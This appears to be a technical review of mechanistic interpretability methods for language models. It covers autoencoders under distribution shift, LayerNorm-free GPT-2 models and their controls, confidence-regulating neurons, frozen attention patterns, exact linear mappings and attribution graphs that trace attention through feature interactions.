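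Researchers can also choose directions by what they distinguish instead of by how much variance they capture. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) used contrasts to find small, interpretable parts of the space that queries and keys share in large language models. In principle, this could pick up a weak but important feature that projection would discard. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) used explicit rules instead, and found that simple ones approximate some features of a language model's attention reasonably well, while other features are hard to describe briefly.

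The most direct evidence on unfamiliar text concerns sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as a sum of a few active features, each with its own direction. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that unfamiliar text changes which directions a model uses most, while the autoencoder's directions stay fixed after training. When they gradually increased the shift in a small artificial network, the autoencoder's error also grew.

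They also devised a repair that leaves the features' activations alone and adjusts only their directions, using about 2,000 unlabelled examples of the new text. The table shows how much the model's prediction error changed when the autoencoder's output replaced the real activations, on prompts designed to induce false answers:

| Model | Original autoencoder | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.0406 | 0.0017 |
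| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0252 | 0.0163 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0652 | 0.0602 |

The repair removed nearly all of the damage in GPT-2 Small, so most of that damage came from directions that no longer fitted the text. It removed much less of the damage in the largest model. Either the mismatch accounts for less of the damage there or the method doesn't correct it well, and these figures don't show which.

Such a mismatch can reverse an explanation. On a prompt where GPT-2 predicted "American", Lim and colleagues examined the three top features of a transcoder, which is similar to an autoencoder but imitates an MLP layer. Together, the features appeared to suppress nationality words when the old directions were used (a score of −0.55) but to promote them after the directions were adjusted (+1.39), although the same features were active at the same strength.

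### When outputs, reasons and internals come apart

Closed models such as GPT-4o don't let users inspect their internals, so users often have to study an open stand-in instead. Chlenski and colleagues designed their comparison of eleven models, described earlier, for this situation.

For a true-or-false question, a model's final vector z determines its answer through a fixed direction v, which points from "false" towards "true". The product z · v is the model's confidence in "true" on a logarithmic scale. If deleting a sentence changes z by Δz, the answer moves by:

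Δz · v = (length of Δz) × (length of v) × (cosine of the angle between them)

A deletion can therefore cause a large internal change without changing the answer, if the internal change is at right angles to v. This lets Chlenski and colleagues test separately whether the size of the disturbance from a deletion is similar in two models and whether the deletion pushes the answer the same way in both. The table gives the share of variation in one model that another accounts for, taking the median pair. The last three rows cover only open models.

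| What the models have to agree on | Deleting sentences | Deleting single words |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 72% | 72% |
| Effect of each deletion on the answer | 45% | 17% |
| Attention to each part of the prompt | 90% | 80% |
| Size of the internal change | 84% | 54% |
| Alignment of that change with v | 20% | 2% |

So the models can match on one of outputs, reasons and internals without matching on the others, and the last two rows suggest where they differ. Deleting a given sentence disturbs the models to a similar degree but affects their answers differently. Measurement noise alone doesn't explain this difference, since repeating the sentence deletions gave at least 91 per cent agreement.

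Across several tests, models agreed more on answers than on deletion effects in 360 of 385 comparisons, but the order can reverse when both models are right. Among true statements that both models judged correctly, the models' confidence shared 21 per cent of its variation, while their deletion effects shared 56 per cent. Models can therefore match closely in their outputs overall but agree weakly on individual cases, and a weak match in confidence doesn't prove that they rely on different evidence.

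A stand-in can also work well on some prompts despite a weaker average. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for counting shared words and 29 per cent for chance. On the other prompts, it was right 47 per cent of the time. Choosing the prompts on which Qwen was most confident did not help.

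*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) reports a more favourable result, with explanations from two Qwen models reaching over 90 per cent fidelity to GPT-4o's own on six tasks. Its method screens stand-ins before using them, and its fidelity score is not directly comparable with a share of variation. Both studies support checking a stand-in on the task at hand. Even if deleting parts of the prompt had identical effects on two models, that would show only that they depend on the same parts, which they could still process differently.

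### Similar scores from different rules

A pair of toy transformers illustrates the difference between scores and algorithms. Both learned to continue sequences in which a six-letter block, such as ABCDEF, repeats four times. One had a single attention layer, modified so that each key also included information about the previous letter, and the other had two ordinary attention layers. Their average losses on test sequences were similar, at 1.24 and 1.40 (lower is better), and both rose to 2.31 on sequences with doubled letters, such as AABBCC.

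Their weights and attention patterns suggested different algorithms. The one-layer model mostly copied the letter five places back, which is the right continuation when a block has six letters. The two-layer model seemed to look for the earliest place where the next letter had occurred. These rules agree on repeating blocks but should differ on XYZRSTABCDEF, where the second block doesn't repeat the first:

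| Continuation | Loss of the one-layer model | Loss of the two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| ABCDEFABCDEF, copying the recent block | 0.73 | 6.42 |
| XYZRSTXYZRST, copying the first block | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The two-layer model strongly preferred the first block, as expected from its proposed algorithm. The one-layer model only slightly preferred the recent block, so the explanation of that model is less certain. The test still revealed a difference between two models whose average scores were similar.

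In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied 270 small transformers trained to judge whether strings of round brackets were valid. On the training data, a model could succeed by checking either that the brackets were properly nested or only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. All 270 reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. On strings such as )(, which have equal numbers but improper nesting, some models followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A few looked only at the first bracket. They can't have relied on that shortcut for familiar strings, because it would have failed on half of the invalid ones. Even a correct account of the rule a model uses on familiar inputs may therefore not describe what it does on unfamiliar ones.

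Attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict which rule a model would follow, but outputs on those strings did not. Some of these patterns didn't implement the rule they predicted. When Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, models with one kind of nesting-related head became better at rejecting improperly nested strings, so those heads had been interfering with the nesting rule even though their patterns helped predict it.

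### What agreement can rule out

Forcing a model's attention to be equal creates a stand-in for it. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6 per cent, but the effects on unfamiliar strings were large. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might therefore have concluded that the detailed attention patterns didn't matter. Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.24) between the effects on the two kinds of input. They suggest that backup circuits may compensate for the missing attention on familiar strings but fail on others.

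Different outputs on an input can rule out a stand-in as a complete account of the original on that input, but they don't show that everything inside the two models differs. In the bracket experiments, one-hot attention sometimes changed the answer even though it picked the same bracket that the original had scored highest. In those cases, a claim about which bracket the head attends to most would still have transferred.

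Matching outputs can rule out a rival explanation only on inputs where the rival predicts a different output. For example, a rule that checks nesting rejects the string )(, while a rule that only compares the numbers of opening and closing parentheses accepts it. Both rules accept every properly nested string, so testing more of those would not distinguish them. *Position* (2026), an essay on the science of AI, recommends tests that preserve the proposed mechanism while breaking the shortcuts that could produce the same answers. Such a test requires at least two definite candidate explanations, which researchers lack for most behaviours of large models.

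Even on well-chosen inputs, matching outputs don't show which features, heads or connections produced them. This also applies to replacement models built from transcoders, which researchers judge partly by how often they predict the same next token as the original. A close statistical match also doesn't show that a stand-in shares the original's ability. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found small models whose predictions correlated highly with a large model's on HellaSwag and COPA, two tests of everyday reasoning, although the small models scored no better than random guessing. A researcher who chose one of these small models for its high correlation would be looking for the mechanism of an ability it doesn't have.

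## Removing layer normalisation and comparing the result with the original

If a stand-in keeps the original's heads and neurons, researchers can measure the same component in both models, which tells them more than comparing outputs does. Removing layer normalisation (LN) allows this comparison, and GPT-2 is the best-documented case. All four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, now have LN-free versions and control models that received the same amount of extra training with LN left in place.

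### What the division hides

Division by σ is the obstacle in LN because it is the only step that researchers cannot fold into neighbouring weights. The problem is easiest to see in a version of LN that skips the mean subtraction, which many newer models use. This version divides by r, the square root of the average squared entry.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and ends at (3, 4). One attention head wrote (3, 0), and everything else together wrote (0, 4). The logit for some token is the second entry after normalisation, so its readout direction is (0, 1):

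| What is in the stream | Vector | r | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | (3, 4) | 3.54 | 1.13 |
| Everything except the head | (0, 4) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Only the head | (3, 0) | 2.12 | 0 |

Direct logit attribution, the usual way to measure the head's contribution, divides the head's output by the recorded r and applies the readout. Here it gives zero, because the head's output has no component in the readout direction. But without the head the logit would have been 1.41 instead of 1.13, so the head's direct effect was to lower the logit by 0.28, which it did only by making r larger.

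The direct effects also don't sum to the logit. Removing the other part, (0, 4), lowers the logit from 1.13 to 0, so its direct effect is 1.13. The two effects sum to 0.85. If r were fixed at 3.54, the head's direct effect would be 0 and the other part's would be 1.13, which would sum to the logit.

### The removal procedure

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, was the first to do this to GPT-2 Small. The method relies on σ varying little from text to text, so a constant should be a fair substitute. The exceptions are the first token and the marker between documents, where σ is much larger. But when Heimersheim fixed σ in every LN at once, the model broke and did not recover. Its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, either stayed far above 20 or became undefined, compared with about 3 for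 the unmodified model.

The model did recover when Heimersheim fixed one LN at a time and trained it a little in between. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to the larger models, and their version goes like this:

1. Fine-tune the intact model briefly on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that resembles GPT-2's training data.
2. In the first layer, take the LN before the MLP and replace σ with its current average, which stays fixed from then on.
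3. Train for a few steps so that the loss can settle, then do the same in the next layer, and so on to the top.
4. Go through the layers again for the LN that feeds the queries and keys, and once more for the LN that feeds the values, which are the vectors that heads copy.
5. Replace the final LN, just before the unembedding.
6. Continue training while the model adapts.

Queries, keys and values normally share one LN, but the procedure splits it because values are more sensitive to its replacement. In GPT-2 Small, the procedure makes the 37 replacements between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run, with about half a million tokens per step.

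Baroni and colleagues also add an auxiliary loss, which penalises the model when σ differs between positions:

auxiliary loss = λ × average of (σ at each position − σ̂)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and σ̂ is the average σ at the final LN, excluding first tokens and document markers. The more uniform σ is, the less replacing it with a constant harms the model. An early version without this penalty worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models. Some runs failed even with the penalty, most often while the researchers were removing the LN that feeds the values.

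An LN-free model therefore differs from its original in more than the missing division. Fine-tuning has changed its weights, and the auxiliary loss has pushed it to keep σ uniform.

### Losses with and without a control

To separate these influences, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of each model for the same number of steps and on the same learning-rate schedule, with LN kept and without the auxiliary loss. The difference between the original and this control is the effect of fine-tuning. The difference between the control and the LN-free model is the effect of removal, including the auxiliary loss. The table gives losses on a filtered part of The Pile, a broad collection of text, from which the researchers had dropped every sequence containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText:

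| GPT-2 model | Original | Control | LN-free | Change from fine-tuning | Change from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | +0.021 | +0.065 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | +0.033 | +0.063 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | +0.073 | +0.009 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | +0.008 | +0.017 |

In GPT-2 Large, nearly all of the damage came from fine-tuning. A comparison without the control would be even more misleading on OpenWebText, where all four LN-free models had lower losses than their originals (2.505 against 2.557 for XL). Their losses fell because of further training on that kind of text, not because LN was removed, and the controls had even lower losses (2.480 for XL).

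Removing layer normalisation raises the loss slightly, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control. For GPT-2 Small, Heimersheim estimated that a loss difference of 0.05 is about what one would expect from cutting the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

The largest LN-free model also failed much more severely on the unfiltered Pile, where its mean loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was only slightly higher, at 1.09 against 1.01, because three of the 10,000 sequences caused almost all of the increase in the mean. In each of the three, the failure began where a line break preceded a form feed, a tab or another line break, in combinations that the fine-tuning text did not contain. The loss on single tokens then reached as much as 5 million. A final LN prevents this by giving the last vector a fixed length, which limits how large the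 logits can become.

This failure isn't an inevitable result of removing LN, however. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, phased out the LNs gradually and all together:

output = g × (normal LN) + (1 − g) × (fixed rescaling)

The gate g falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. The fully LN-free XL model had a loss of 2.65 on The Pile, compared with 2.53 for a version that kept only the final LN. So two LN-free copies of one original can behave very differently on unusual text, and a researcher who finds something odd in one should check whether it also appears in the other.

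### Exact attribution, but in which model?

Baroni and colleagues measured how far direct logit attribution differs from the true direct effect in three versions of GPT-2 Small. They computed both for every attention head on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, then divided the average error by the average size of the true effect. The error was 49 per cent in the original, 58 per cent in the control and zero in the LN-free model. The confidence intervals for the original and the control are wide and overlap, so fine-tuning may not have made attribution any worse.

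The zero follows from the algebra, because the two quantities are the same once the divisor is constant. The 49 per cent is more informative because it describes the original model and is a reason for caution when using direct logit attribution on it.

An attribution from the LN-free model is exact only for that model and may be wrong for the original. Suppose a head adds exactly 0.8 to the logit for "Rome" in the LN-free model. Fine-tuning has changed that head's weights and the components that feed it, and the head's output no longer affects any divisor. In the original, the same head might add 0.8 or 0.3, or might lower the logit. Baroni and colleagues compared each model's attributions with direct effects in that same model, so their experiment doesn't show how well the LN-free attributions predict direct effects in the original.

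Researchers can also find a head's direct effect in the original without a stand-in, by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream, applying the final LN again and reading off the new logits. In the LN-free model, however, contributions sum to the whole logit, so it makes sense to ask what share each head supplied, a question that may have no good answer in the original.

### Attribution patching did not improve

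Activation patching needs a separate run for every value that a researcher wants to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by treating the model as if it were linear near its current state:

estimated effect = (sensitivity of the output to the value) × (new value − old value)

The sensitivity is a gradient, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every value. In the example above, the gradient implies that removing the head's (3, 0) would raise the logit by 0.41. The true rise is 0.28, because r changes as the head's output is removed and the gradient is only accurate for small steps. With a constant r, the estimate would be exact. Many researchers therefore suspected that LN was a major source of error in attribution patching.

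Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing LN makes attribution patching more accurate. They used 480 prompts from the IOI task, in which the model must work out which of two people received something. They patched the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching is known to do badly, and compared the attribution patching estimates with the results of activation patching. The estimates were no more accurate in the LN-free model than in the control. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The remaining nonlinear steps, in attention and the MLP layers, evidently cause most of the error. Removing LN makes the last step of the model linear, but the effect of a patch in an early layer still passes through the attention and MLP layers that follow.

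The same experiment gives modest evidence of transfer. Attribution patching gave very similar layer-by-layer results in the original, the control and the LN-free model, so the information about the names is probably in roughly the same places in all three. Patching the whole stream is too coarse to show whether the same heads move that information.

### Neurons that keep their weights and lose their effect

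The clearest failure of transfer concerns a few neurons in the last MLP layer. These neurons have unusually large output weights, even though training penalises large weights, but they barely favour any token over another. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains what they do.

GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on any logit. The neurons write almost entirely in those directions. This makes the stream longer, so the final LN divides by a larger σ and all the logits shrink together. The head that wrote (3, 0) in the example works the same way. Shrinking the logits keeps them in the same order but lowers the model's confidence. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first gets 88 per cent of the probability. If both logits are halved, it gets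 73 per cent.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation, first letting σ change in response and then holding σ at its recorded value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding σ fixed made no significant difference. For six of the suspected confidence neurons it made a large difference, and some of these kept only a small fraction of their effect. Direct logit attribution misses such neurons because it holds σ fixed. Stolfo and colleagues found them in several model families, in models as large as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

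If this account is right, the neurons should have no effect in an LN-free model. Baroni and colleagues checked three of them in GPT-2 Medium, numbers 1083, 1108 and 3144. The original, the control and the LN-free model all have these neurons, with the same large weights and weak preference between tokens. In the original, fixing any one of the three at its average changed the loss, and fixing all three lowered the entropy of the output by more than 3 per cent. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens, so lower entropy means more confidence. The effects were smaller in the control and disappeared in the LN-free model.

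The experiment supports the explanation of how these neurons work in the original, but only because Stolfo and colleagues had already worked out that explanation there. A researcher who began with the LN-free model would have found three neurons with large weights and no effect, and might have wrongly concluded that GPT-2 doesn't use them. Someone who compared only the weights would have wrongly assumed that the neurons still regulate confidence in the LN-free model. Finding a component that looks the same in both models therefore doesn't show that it plays the same role in each.

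Fine-tuning explains part of the change, since the neurons also weakened in the control. The set of directions with almost no effect on the logits shrank slightly during fine-tuning, which may be the reason, but Baroni and colleagues are not sure. The finding also does not fully hold across the original models. Baroni and colleagues report in their summary of the work that the top three neurons of GPT-2 XL push confidence in the opposite direction to those of GPT-2 Small, with about a tenth of the strength.

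The original GPT-2 uses LN to regulate its confidence through these neurons, and it stops working if someone fixes every σ without retraining. A model may therefore be using LN even if it can learn to do without it. This complicates a common argument, made by Heimersheim, that the LN-free model's good performance is evidence that LN matters little for language modelling and that researchers who treat it as linear are probably not missing important behaviour. Baroni and colleagues wrote in 2025 that LN could not play a substantial role in language modelling, but the 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, makes only the more careful claim that these models can perform comparably without it.

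### The first token

In ordinary transformers, the vector at the first position grows far longer than the others. In GPT-2 Medium, its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, in both the original and the control. In the LN-free model, it stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, much like the vectors at other positions. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but the same change appeared in runs without that loss, so removing layer normalisation is probably the cause. A single constant divisor can't suit both a vector of length 3,600 and one of length 400, so their lengths have to become more similar.

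Researchers have linked this long first vector to attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token regardless of what it is. Baroni and colleagues counted a head as a sink if it put at least 30 per cent of its attention on the first token. By that measure, 55 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 Medium are sinks, compared with 45 per cent in the LN-free version. Baroni and colleagues don't give a figure for the control, so some of the drop could come from fine-tuning.

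More surprisingly, more than four fifths of the sinks remained even though the first vector lost most of its extra length. The LN-free model must have some other way to direct attention to the first token. The original may already have this other way, or the LN-free model may have learned it during fine-tuning. Finding out would require a test in the original, such as shortening its first vector and counting the sinks again.

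### Why the LN-free models are overconfident

In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the output fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53 in the LN-free model. The calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues print the original model's error as 0.0019, but give a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the intended value is almost certainly 0.019. With that value, the error slightly less than doubled, whereas the printed figure would imply an eighteenfold increase.

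Baroni and colleagues concluded that the LN-free model's overconfidence has more complicated causes than the loss of the confidence neurons. When they disabled the top three of these neurons in the control for GPT-2 Small, its entropy fell to about 2.785, the same as the LN-free model's. But the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, so the LN-free model was making worse predictions for some other reason.

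Kanavalau and colleagues suggest why logits can grow when the final LN is removed. With a final LN in place, lengthening the last vector has no effect on the output, so it cannot reduce the loss. Without the final LN, doubling the vector's length doubles the logits. If the correct token has a logit of 4 and its only rival has 2, doubling both raises the probability of the correct token from 88 to 98 per cent. The loss falls although the model has learned nothing about the text. They proved that whenever the correct token ranks first, a small training step lengthens the vector. In small models that they trained on children's stories, the logits grew rapidly without the final normalisation, and a penalty that held the vector near a fixed length largely stopped this.

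Baroni and colleagues' auxiliary loss compares σ with an average that can drift, so it doesn't fix the overall scale in the same way. Growing logits could therefore explain much of the overconfidence in their models, though the experiment on children's stories doesn't establish that. Baroni and colleagues' 2026 conference slides still list the cause as an open question.

For GPT-2 XL, the control changes the picture:

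| GPT-2 XL | Original | Control | LN-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the output | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

The LN-free model is more confident than the original but less confident than the control, because fine-tuning lowered the entropy and removing LN raised it part of the way back. Without the control, a researcher would have attributed the drop in entropy to removing LN. Calibration error, however, rose only when LN was removed. For GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues report the drop in entropy only between the original and the LN-free model, so it is unclear how much of that drop is due to fine-tuning.

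### Circuits found in LN-free models

When Heimersheim released the first LN-free GPT-2, he wrote that nobody knew whether mechanistic findings from it would transfer to the original. That is still largely true, as no published work seems to have found a circuit in an LN-free model and then tested it in the original model.

The closest study is Somani (2026), *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, which sought circuits simple enough for a computer to prove things about them. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small with simpler attention and MLP functions, then removed its 25 layer normalisations, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. The task was to decide whether a quotation should close with a single or a double mark. The final circuit consists of the first MLP layer and one attention head in a later layer. Somani replaced the head's attention pattern with a short explicit program and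 retrained only the weights the head uses to copy information. A computer then proved that the circuit picks the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set.

The proof covers the modified model, and Somani does not claim that the unmodified one contains this circuit. There is also reason to doubt that the circuit would fully explain how the unmodified model does the task. Before installing any programs, Somani ablated the two heads that the search had first picked out, and the LN-free model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it had another way to do the task.

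Such a circuit would be fairly easy to test in the original GPT-2 models, because each head in the LN-free version has a known counterpart. A researcher could ablate the same heads on the same prompts in the original, the control and the LN-free model. If the ablations had similar effects in the control and the LN-free model but different effects in the original, fine-tuning would be the likely reason.

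Ablating part of the original model also changes σ, which rescales the input to every later component. A comment on the forum version of *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* points out that the final LN helps models compensate for ablated parts in this way. The same circuit could therefore seem more important in an LN-free model, where this compensation doesn't happen. Replaying the σ values recorded before the ablation removes this difference. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in the original GPT-2 Small to test whether its method for detecting backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, was only picking up the rescaling. With σ fixed, the method separated the known backup heads from other heads better, scoring 0.983 out of 1, up from 0.941. The signal from the backup heads therefore doesn't come from LN, and this result doesn't need to be transferred because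 it was obtained in the original model.

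## Freezing attention patterns on a single prompt

Fine-tuning a model to work without LN changes its weights, so findings about the fine-tuned model may not hold for the original. Researchers can avoid this by running the original once on one prompt, recording its attention patterns and LN divisors, and treating them as constants. This stand-in keeps all the original weights and gives exactly the same output on that prompt. It is simpler than the original because it doesn't recompute the attention patterns or divisors.

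### Why the frozen model is linear

Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns of transformers with attention layers only, and left LN out of their equations. In such a model, a head's output at position i is:

head output at i = sum over positions j of Aᵢⱼ × W_O W_V xⱼ

xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. The head is nonlinear only because it computes A from the residual stream. Once A is constant, the head only multiplies vectors by fixed numbers and matrices and adds the results. The residual stream sums the heads' outputs, and the unembedding is another fixed matrix, so the whole model is linear from the token vectors to the logits.

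Multiplying out the layers turns each logit into a sum over paths. In a one-layer model, one path runs directly from the current token to the unembedding, and each of the others runs from some token through one head. A two-layer model also has paths that run through two heads in sequence. In a hypothetical example, the first head puts 0.5 of its attention on an earlier position and doubles what it copies, and the second puts 0.8 of its attention on the first head's output and triples what it copies. The path through both heads multiplies the starting value by 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Nothing else in the frozen model can change this factor, so each path's contribution is exact and the contributions sum to the logit.

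The sum can be very long. A path can go through any head in a layer or skip the layer, so a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion. Elhage and colleagues used freezing to find out which paths were worth analyzing in a two-layer model. They replayed the recorded patterns, removed all paths that passed through more than a chosen number of heads, and measured the loss. Because the patterns were fixed, removing paths couldn't change where the heads attended. Paths through two heads mattered little, although Elhage and colleagues suspected that they would matter more in larger models.

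### What a head copies and where it reads

Freezing separates the two jobs of a head. The output-value (OV) part, the matrix W_O W_V, does the copying. The query-key (QK) part determines where to read, through a score for each pair of positions:

score for i reading from j = xᵢ · W_QK xⱼ

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, and a softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern. The frozen model keeps the OV part but replaces the QK part with the attention pattern it produced on one prompt.

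In a one-layer model, both parts can be written out as tables of tokens, and the split explains some odd mistakes. Suppose a head attends to an earlier "keep" from both "in" and "at", which helps the model write "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its OV part makes "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever the head attends to "keep", whichever word it attends from. The head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models.

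In a two-layer model, what a first-layer head copies can affect where a second-layer head attends, and induction heads depend on this. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, a first-layer head copies information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". The induction head's key at "Sally" then matches its query at the second "Aunt", so it attends to "Sally" and copies the name. A frozen model keeps the final copying step, but the head's attention to "Sally" is now a constant and is no longer computed from that match.

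### What happens away from the recorded run

A model with frozen attention patterns misses any effect that a feature has through those patterns. Suppose one head reads from two positions, which hold the values +1 and −1. Their scores are equal, so each gets half of the attention and the output is 0. A feature then raises the first score by ln 3. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, so the first position now gets three times as much attention as the second. The pattern becomes 0.75 and 0.25, and the output becomes 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The frozen model still predicts 0 because its pattern stays at 0.5 and 0.5.

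Ameisen and colleagues liken their own frozen stand-in to a Taylor approximation, of which a tangent line is the simplest kind. Both match the original at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. But a tangent line also has the right slope at that point, and the frozen model may not:

| Increase in the first score | Output of the original | Tangent line | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
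| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| ln 3 (about 1.10) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |

The frozen model can completely miss the effect of even a tiny change. Its predictions are most reliable for changes that affect what heads copy without altering their attention patterns.

Freezing the LN divisor causes errors in the size of LN's output. In the earlier example, the simpler version of LN divides the residual stream (3, 4) by 3.54. If we add 30 to the first entry, the frozen model still divides by 3.54, so that entry becomes 33/3.54, or 9.3. In the original, the divisor rises to 23.5 and the result is only 1.4. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this explains what they saw when they made the same change in the original and in the frozen stand-in. The directions of the later effects drifted apart gradually over the layers, but their sizes could diverge catastrophically.

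### Exact linear maps of whole language models

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) extended freezing to complete modern models, including their MLP layers. The method writes each nonlinear step as A(x) · x, where the multiplier A(x) depends on the input x, and fixes A(x) at its value on one prompt. This produces one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's starting vector by its matrix and adding the products gives the model's final vector, with a relative error of about one in a million at ordinary computing precision. Golden applied the method to models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* used more precise arithmetic to bring the error below 10⁻¹³ for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

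These figures confirm that the algebra and the code are right, but they are not evidence about mechanism, because the method guarantees the match. For example, if we write x² as x times x and freeze the first factor at 3, the frozen version, 3x, gives exactly 9 at x = 3 but has the wrong slope there. At x = 4 it gives 12, while the tangent line gives 15 and the true answer is 16.

The exact map also isn't unique. Llama's MLP layers multiply two readings of the residual stream, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Ignoring that function, suppose the first reading is 2 because of the word "bridge" and the second is 3 because of "Marin", so the product is 6. Freezing the first reading credits all 6 to "Marin", and freezing the second credits all 6 to "bridge". Both versions reproduce the output exactly. Golden's convention of freezing the reading that goes through the nonlinear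 function is reasonable, but the division of credit depends partly on that choice.

Golden's more informative results concern what the matrices contain. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest input directions of its matrices correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the strongest output directions to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". Golden also computed a matrix from a middle layer on the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into a run of Qwen 3 8B on "Here is a painting of the". The model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge, so the matrix carries usable information about the bridge. The experiment doesn't show whether the original relies on the same information when it writes about the bridge on its own.

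Golden acknowledges that the matrices change greatly even a short distance from the original input, but considers this less important for language models because real inputs are always tokens rather than points between them. This is a fair reply if the aim is to describe one run. But to test a claim about mechanism, researchers need experiments such as replacing a word or ablating a head, which also move the model away from the recorded run.

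### Prompts where attention is the crux

Ameisen and colleagues combine transcoders with frozen attention patterns and frozen LN divisors, then draw attribution graphs of how the transcoders' features influence one another on a prompt. They report that freezing attention makes these graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects features for "Sally" at the earlier mention directly to the output "Sally". It correctly shows which word the model copied, but not why the model copied that word rather than another. For this prompt, earlier work on induction heads in tiny models explains more than the newer method.

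The second prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to features for the letter B and for text that follows "(b)". It leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model determined that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that were active on correct answers. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the researchers could only guess how the features directed attention to option B.

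A missing connection in such a graph is therefore weak evidence that two things are unconnected. For example, when a small 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns. They also chose most of their case studies from prompts where attention was not the key part of the computation, so the success of those studies doesn't show how well the method works on prompts in general.

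### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to recover the missing part. An attention score is the product of a query-side vector, a fixed matrix and a key-side vector. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum over pairs of (strength of the query feature) × (strength of the key feature) × (how well W_QK matches the two) + terms for biases and unexplained remainders

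This shows why a head scored a position highly. To find out which heads matter, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of each connection in the graph passes through each head. The number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so they describe the residual stream in sparse features at every layer, and each connection then crosses only one layer. This loses the linear treatment of MLP layers that transcoders allow, so their attributions through those layers may hold only for the prompt being studied.

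They then tested the resulting explanations by strengthening or suppressing features in Haiku itself, in most cases only where particular heads computed their attention:

| Task | What the heads respond to | Effect of the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Complete "Aunt" with "Sally" | Features at "Sally" for the name of an aunt or uncle | Without them, Haiku gives generic aunts' names |
| Give the opposite of "petit" (small) in French | "Opposite" features at the end of the prompt, among others | Suppressing them leads to synonyms such as "faible" |
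| Choose the year World War II ended | "Correct answer" features at option B | Moving them to another option shifts the answer |
| Say whether a banana is yellow | Whether the colour fits the features for "banana" | Replacing "yellow" with "red" features flips "Yes" to "No" |

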